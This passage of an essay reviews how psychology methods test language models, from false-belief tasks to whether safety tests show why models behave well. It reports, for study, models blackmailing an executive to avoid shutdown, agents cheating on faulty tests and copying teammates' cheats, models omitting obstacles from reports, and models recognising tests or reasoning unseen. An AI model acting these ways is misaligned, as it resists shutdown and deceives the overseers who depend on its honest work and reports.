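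Wang and colleagues warn against applying this finding directly to children. The finding counts against the idea that any good learner of word patterns would use the evidence in the predicted way, and it gives psychologists a new effect to look for in people.

Controlled rearing is expensive because every change to the text requires training a new model, so researchers mostly use small ones. It may also work with larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from training data and found that this became more effective as models grew. For their largest model, the filtering reduced medical ability about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have. Material about mistaken beliefs would be much harder to remove than medical material, because it appears in most novels and a good deal of ordinary conversation.

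### Testing a model at every age

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its training. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same test, and none retains anything from an earlier session, whereas a child who took the same test every month would soon get used to it.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested checkpoints from two families of open models, OLMo 2 (2024) and Pythia (2023), on 192 short passages like Maxi's story. In one, David leaves some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is away or while he is there. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge".

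Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training. The smallest OLMo 2 model was trained on plenty of text but did not improve, while the Pythia models were trained on much less and stayed at chance whatever their size. The 13-billion model generally identified where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it did well on false beliefs. We would expect this order if a learner has to follow the events before working out what David believes about them.

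Other results don't fit this picture well. The model was poor at identifying who had originally put the wine in the garage. It also tended to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", although Marta had moved the wine herself. When David saw the move, the model's accuracy fell suddenly late in training if the last sentence contained "thinks". It seems to have learned that what somebody "thinks" is often false, much like the children who expect Maxi to be wrong whatever he has seen.

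At the end of this first stage of training, the model did worse than chance on false-belief passages without the word "thinks". It did much better after later training on instructions and preferred answers. A researcher who saw only the finished model would not know how late the ability appeared or what kind of training helped produce it.

Even if one ability clearly appeared before another during training, that would not prove that the later one depends on the earlier one. Children walk before they read, but walking does not teach them to read. To test for dependence, researchers would have to prevent the earlier ability from developing, or disrupt it in the trained model, and check whether the later one is also impaired.

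### Reading and altering the inside

Researchers can train a small program to predict something from a model's internal activity, such as whether David saw the wine move. If the program succeeds, that activity contains the information, but Lin points out that the model may not be using it. Researchers therefore also alter the model and see whether its answers change, much as Pfungst checked his cue by producing it on purpose.

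Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this approach to separate recitation from more general abilities. They estimated how sharply a model's errors would grow if they slightly changed each component of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing a component that stores one memorised passage damages the model's recall of that passage but little else, so the average effect over a lot of text is small. Changing a component that many tasks share has a moderate effect across the text, so the average effect is larger.

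The researchers then removed the components with the smallest average effects. The model recited far less of its training data. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still reason logically and find facts in a text it was given.

A psychologist could make the same edit before giving a model a false-belief test. If the model still passed, it probably wasn't reciting a memorised answer. A failure would be ambiguous, because the edit also harms arithmetic, even on sums the model has not memorised. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialised parts of the model, and false-belief reasoning might too.

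### How much could language alone teach?

Models can also help researchers study people. If a model trained only on text shows the same effect as people, people could in principle have learned it from language. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 41 open models the same passages about David's wine and similar objects. They compared the models with 613 people, who had each completed one passage.

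People gave the right location 82.7% of the time and the best models 74.5%. Fourteen of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character knew about the move, but none could fully account for people's answers. Even after allowing for a model's probabilities, the researchers could predict people's answers better if they also knew whether the character had seen the move.

The word "thinks" gave a different result. Earlier work had found that it made GPT-3 more likely to choose the object's original place, so Trott and colleagues looked for the same bias in people and found it. The bias in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. People could therefore have learned from language to expect that what somebody "thinks" is wrong.

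If a model shows an effect, its training must have contained enough information to produce it. Results are harder to interpret when models fall short, because they may simply be poor learners. Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, which might have closed the gap, because too little is known about their training. Some of the 41 models they tested had also been trained to follow instructions, so even this baseline does not come purely from predicting text.

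A match between a model and children also doesn't show that children learn the same way. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children. Children may make up the difference with concepts they already have, what they see and hear, and conversation. A model that needs 10,000 childhoods of text to pass a test is poor evidence that one childhood of text would be enough. Misra and Mahowald's models are a fairer baseline because they were trained on only 100 million words, although they went through those words up to 20 times.

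### Is "imitation or understanding" a false choice?

Some people object to the question itself, because a model's abilities come in degrees. The forum post *Against LLM Reductionism* accepts that models often memorise but argues that they can also learn general methods. It cites small networks that learned a fully general way to add. Merullo and colleagues describe a continuum from reciting a passage to reasoning from scratch. A model that has memorised that Paris is the capital of France, for example, can still use that fact in sentences it has never seen.

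Misra and Mahowald's example shows how small the steps between imitation and understanding can be. One model might accept only the phrase "a beautiful five days in Texas". Another might also accept it with four days or New York, or accept "an astonishing 200 pages". A third might also reject "a blue five pencils", which requires some ability to tell which adjectives can describe a group as a whole. There is no obvious point in this series where imitation ends and understanding begins.

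The objection is a good reason to avoid a single verdict on a whole system, and it applies equally to children, such as those who had a rule for "wugs" but had apparently memorised "glasses". But an experiment only has to distinguish two ways of answering a particular puzzle, as the altered alphabets do, even if there are many degrees between them.

If abilities come in degrees, researchers need to say how far each one extends. After training on rewritten MuSR questions, OLMo 3 did better on other MuSR questions but no better on detective stories. It could not have memorised the answers to those other questions, because they were new to it, but the results don't establish that it learned to reason about stories.

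## Can these tests show why an AI system behaves well?

A model may behave well in only a narrow range of situations, just as it may do well on only one set of questions. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a test in which a model reads a company's email and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Suppose a newer model reads the same emails and does not use the affair against him.

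An AI system that refuses to blackmail someone in a test may be repeating phrases that people and earlier models have used when refusing to do so. Its developer may have trained it on many similar cases. It may have recognised that it was being tested. Or it may have a general disposition not to coerce people.

These explanations predict different behaviour in new situations. A model that has only picked up phrases may condemn blackmail when asked about it, yet still commit it when given an email account. A model trained on similar cases should behave well in those, but the training should not help with a different temptation, such as hiding a bad result. A model that behaved well because it recognised the test should behave worse when the situation looks like ordinary work. A model with a general disposition to behave well should do so in all these situations.

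### Training on the test or on the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what is in effect a transfer experiment on this question. The researchers mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which had finished its initial training on text before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so contamination was not a concern. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

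The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a very similar temptation, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples using an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within society's rules, and deleted the instruction before training. In these examples, the assistant still resisted every temptation, but it now tended to discuss its values and reasons. Training on the new examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

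In another set of examples, a user asked for advice about their own dilemma, and the assistant faced no temptation itself. In one, an engineer at a power company asked whether automated defences against hackers should be allowed to cut off more of the network without waiting for human approval.

| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Assistant resists a similar temptation | 15% |
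| Assistant resists and gives more of its reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Assistant gives advice, first version of its answers | 19% |
| Assistant gives advice, rewritten answers | about 1% |

For the last row, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on advice hardly helped without this step, so the benefit came from the content of the answers. The advice examples also contained only about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of temptations.

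These three tests can't show whether the model's behaviour changed in general or only in situations like those tested. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also ran automated audits for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on temptations similar to those in the tests did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar temptations before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

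The advice examples were more similar to the tests than they seem. The researchers produced them by describing the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asking a model for relevant principles. In many of them, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the three tests tempt a model to do the same. The model had to apply what it learned from giving advice to its own actions, but the moral problem was not very different. The audits are better evidence of a general change, although they too cover a limited range of misbehaviour.

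Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. A model might learn to recite such documents without acting on them, so the researchers compared models trained on different collections. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. They may have absorbed its principles, or more training may have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so they had not fully adopted the character they could describe.

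In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging overall judgement in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice result, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training did not generalise. Developers therefore have to test how far each kind of training generalises, and can't assume that giving reasons will always be enough.

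### Cheating after a teammate cheats

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents had instructions to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to pass the tests. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

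Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a file showing each teammate's previous code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents may have been copying their teammates, or they may have learned that cheating works. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat labelled either "accepted" or "rejected". An agent that only copies its teammates should cheat equally often with either label, while one that has learned what works should cheat only when the label is "accepted".

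Neither explanation accounted for all the results. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision to accept it and penalised the cheater. Warnings also worked less well when the cheat was labelled as accepted. After an honest teammate's warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat with that label, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one.

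Copying a rejected cheat may not be blind imitation. The agents could run the tests, so they could see that the cheating code passed regardless of its label. Vaid therefore also used an AI reviewer that read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Still, 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. The agents may have learned from a teammate's example how to pass the faulty test, even if they did not learn that passing this way was acceptable.

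Psychologists have similarly found that people can learn how to do something without choosing to do it. In 1965 Albert Bandura showed preschool children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied the attack less than those who saw the adult rewarded. When Bandura then offered all the children treats for reproducing what they had seen, the difference disappeared, so the children who saw the punishment had learned the attack as well as the others.

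Many of Vaid's agents could work out how to cheat without an example to copy, once they knew what the system rewarded. When lone agents read a sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group that had neither that sentence nor any teammate's work, only 4 of 68 did.

Vaid next gave agents a new problem and an empty file, so that they could not reuse the earlier code. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. But the first problem was still in the conversation, so an agent might have been continuing what it had just done. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the example had much less influence, and the figures were 39% and 32%.

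Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. This is good evidence that it could resist copying this example, but weaker evidence of a general disposition. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The problems also came from a published collection, so Opus 5.5 might have recognised them.

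### Moral reasoning and its imitation

A model can also give a good moral answer without taking account of what makes it good. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a proposal in *Nature* for testing this. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, they distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. The worry is that a model's good answers hide a lack of moral competence, whereas psychologists often worry about underestimating the competence of children who perform poorly.

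A model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the "facsimile problem". The DeepMind proposal recommends testing models on unfamiliar cases, including an unusual family relationship created by artificial insemination. A model that relies on similar-looking cases might condemn the arrangement as incest without checking whether the usual objections to incest apply.

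The proposal also recommends changing both morally relevant and irrelevant details of a case. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but most people think it is fine when you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Researchers need both kinds of change because a model that labels every lie wrong will pass the weekday test, and one that changes its answer whenever any detail changes may pass the party test.

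Models have failed tests that change only plainly irrelevant details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgements could shift when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of whether a model identifies the same moral features after irrelevant changes. The test doesn't need another language model to judge whether each answer is right, since that judge would already need the competence being tested. But a model could pass by making the same mistake every time.

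Prepared cases can make moral reasoning look easier than it is, because they often draw attention to the facts that matter. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, found that on existing cases, models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics. But several models did worse than people on new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Long descriptions also test attention, so some of the failures may have had little to do with ethics. Still, noticing which facts matter is part of making a moral decision, because in real situations nobody has picked them out in advance.

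People in different cultures also disagree about some moral questions, so a model that departs from the expected answer may be following another defensible view. Even a model that passed all these tests might lack moral competence in a stronger sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some people reserve the term "moral competence" for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Changing the details of a case can show which considerations affect a model's answer, but not whether the model cares about them.

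### Recognising a test

A model may behave well because something in the situation suggests a test, much as Clever Hans relied on cues his questioners did not know they were giving. For example, the company in a test may be obviously fictional, or a secret may turn up in the emails just when it would be useful. Researchers can leave such clues unintentionally, and a model can respond to them without knowing who is testing it or why.

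Developers now check new models for signs that they recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, found more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. If recognising a test makes a model behave better, similar scores could hide slightly worse behaviour in ordinary use.

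A model that recognises a test can still behave well for reasons other than being tested, just as an honest person stays honest during an inspection. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

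One solution is to make the test resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation based on the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent, to forecast how the model might misbehave. Material from real work should contain fewer clues that it is a test than material about an invented company. But it may also contain few serious temptations, so a model could behave well because it has little opportunity to misbehave.

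Researchers can also keep the test the same and make the model less likely to recognise it as a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses work in which Anthropic altered the internal activity linked to recognising tests in a Claude Sonnet model. A simple method worked better than complicated ones. If the model then behaves worse, it may have been behaving well partly because it recognised the test. Researchers should compare the result with the effects of other changes of the same size, because any change to a model's internal activity might affect its behaviour.

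Reading what a model writes about its decision isn't enough to show why it behaved well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So a model may have recognised that it was being tested even if it doesn't say so.

### Why did the model admit its mistake?

In two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much less common. The models could therefore report such problems, but often didn't without a reminder. It would be just as useful to know why a model does report a problem.

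In a hypothetical experiment, an AI agent writes a program to add up a shop's monthly sales and sends the owner the total. It then reads a log showing that the program counted March twice. The owner asks, "Are you sure about this?" and the agent admits the mistake.

The agent may have learned to apologise whenever someone questions its work. Its developer may have trained it to admit mistakes in calculations. It may have noticed that the shop's records are suspiciously tidy and concluded that it is being tested. Or it may generally tell people about mistakes that affect them.

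The researchers run the original version and three others to tell these explanations apart. The owner asks the same question in all four. In the second, the log shows that the total is correct. In the third, the agent arranges deliveries instead, and the log shows that it sent a parcel to the wrong address. The fourth has the same mistake as the original, but in records from a real shop, with nothing to suggest a test.

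| Explanation | Original version | Total is correct | Parcel went to the wrong address | Looks like ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned apology | Admits mistake | Apologises anyway | Admits mistake | Admits mistake |
| Training on similar cases | Admits mistake | Says total is correct | Doesn't admit mistake | Admits mistake |
| Test recognition | Admits mistake | Says total is correct | Admits mistake | Doesn't admit mistake |
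| General disposition | Admits mistake | Says total is correct | Admits mistake | Admits mistake |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results across the four versions, though the original version alone can't tell them apart. If the agent admitted its mistake only somewhat less often in the fourth version than in the original, recognising the test would probably explain only part of its honesty.

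An agent might also stay silent about the parcel because it did not understand the log, so the researchers should show the log to other copies of the model and ask what went wrong. They should also ask some copies whether each version looks like a test, because a version the researchers consider ordinary may look like a test to the model.

A test with one parcel is not enough to show that the agent generally admits mistakes, because the developer may also have trained it on delivery mistakes. The researchers would need to test many kinds of mistake, including some that the owner would never discover. They could also use Vaid's method and show the agent a record in which the system rejected another agent's work after that agent admitted a mistake. An agent that admits mistakes only because it has learned that doing so is rewarded should then admit them less often, while one that wants the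 owner to have the right total should still admit them.
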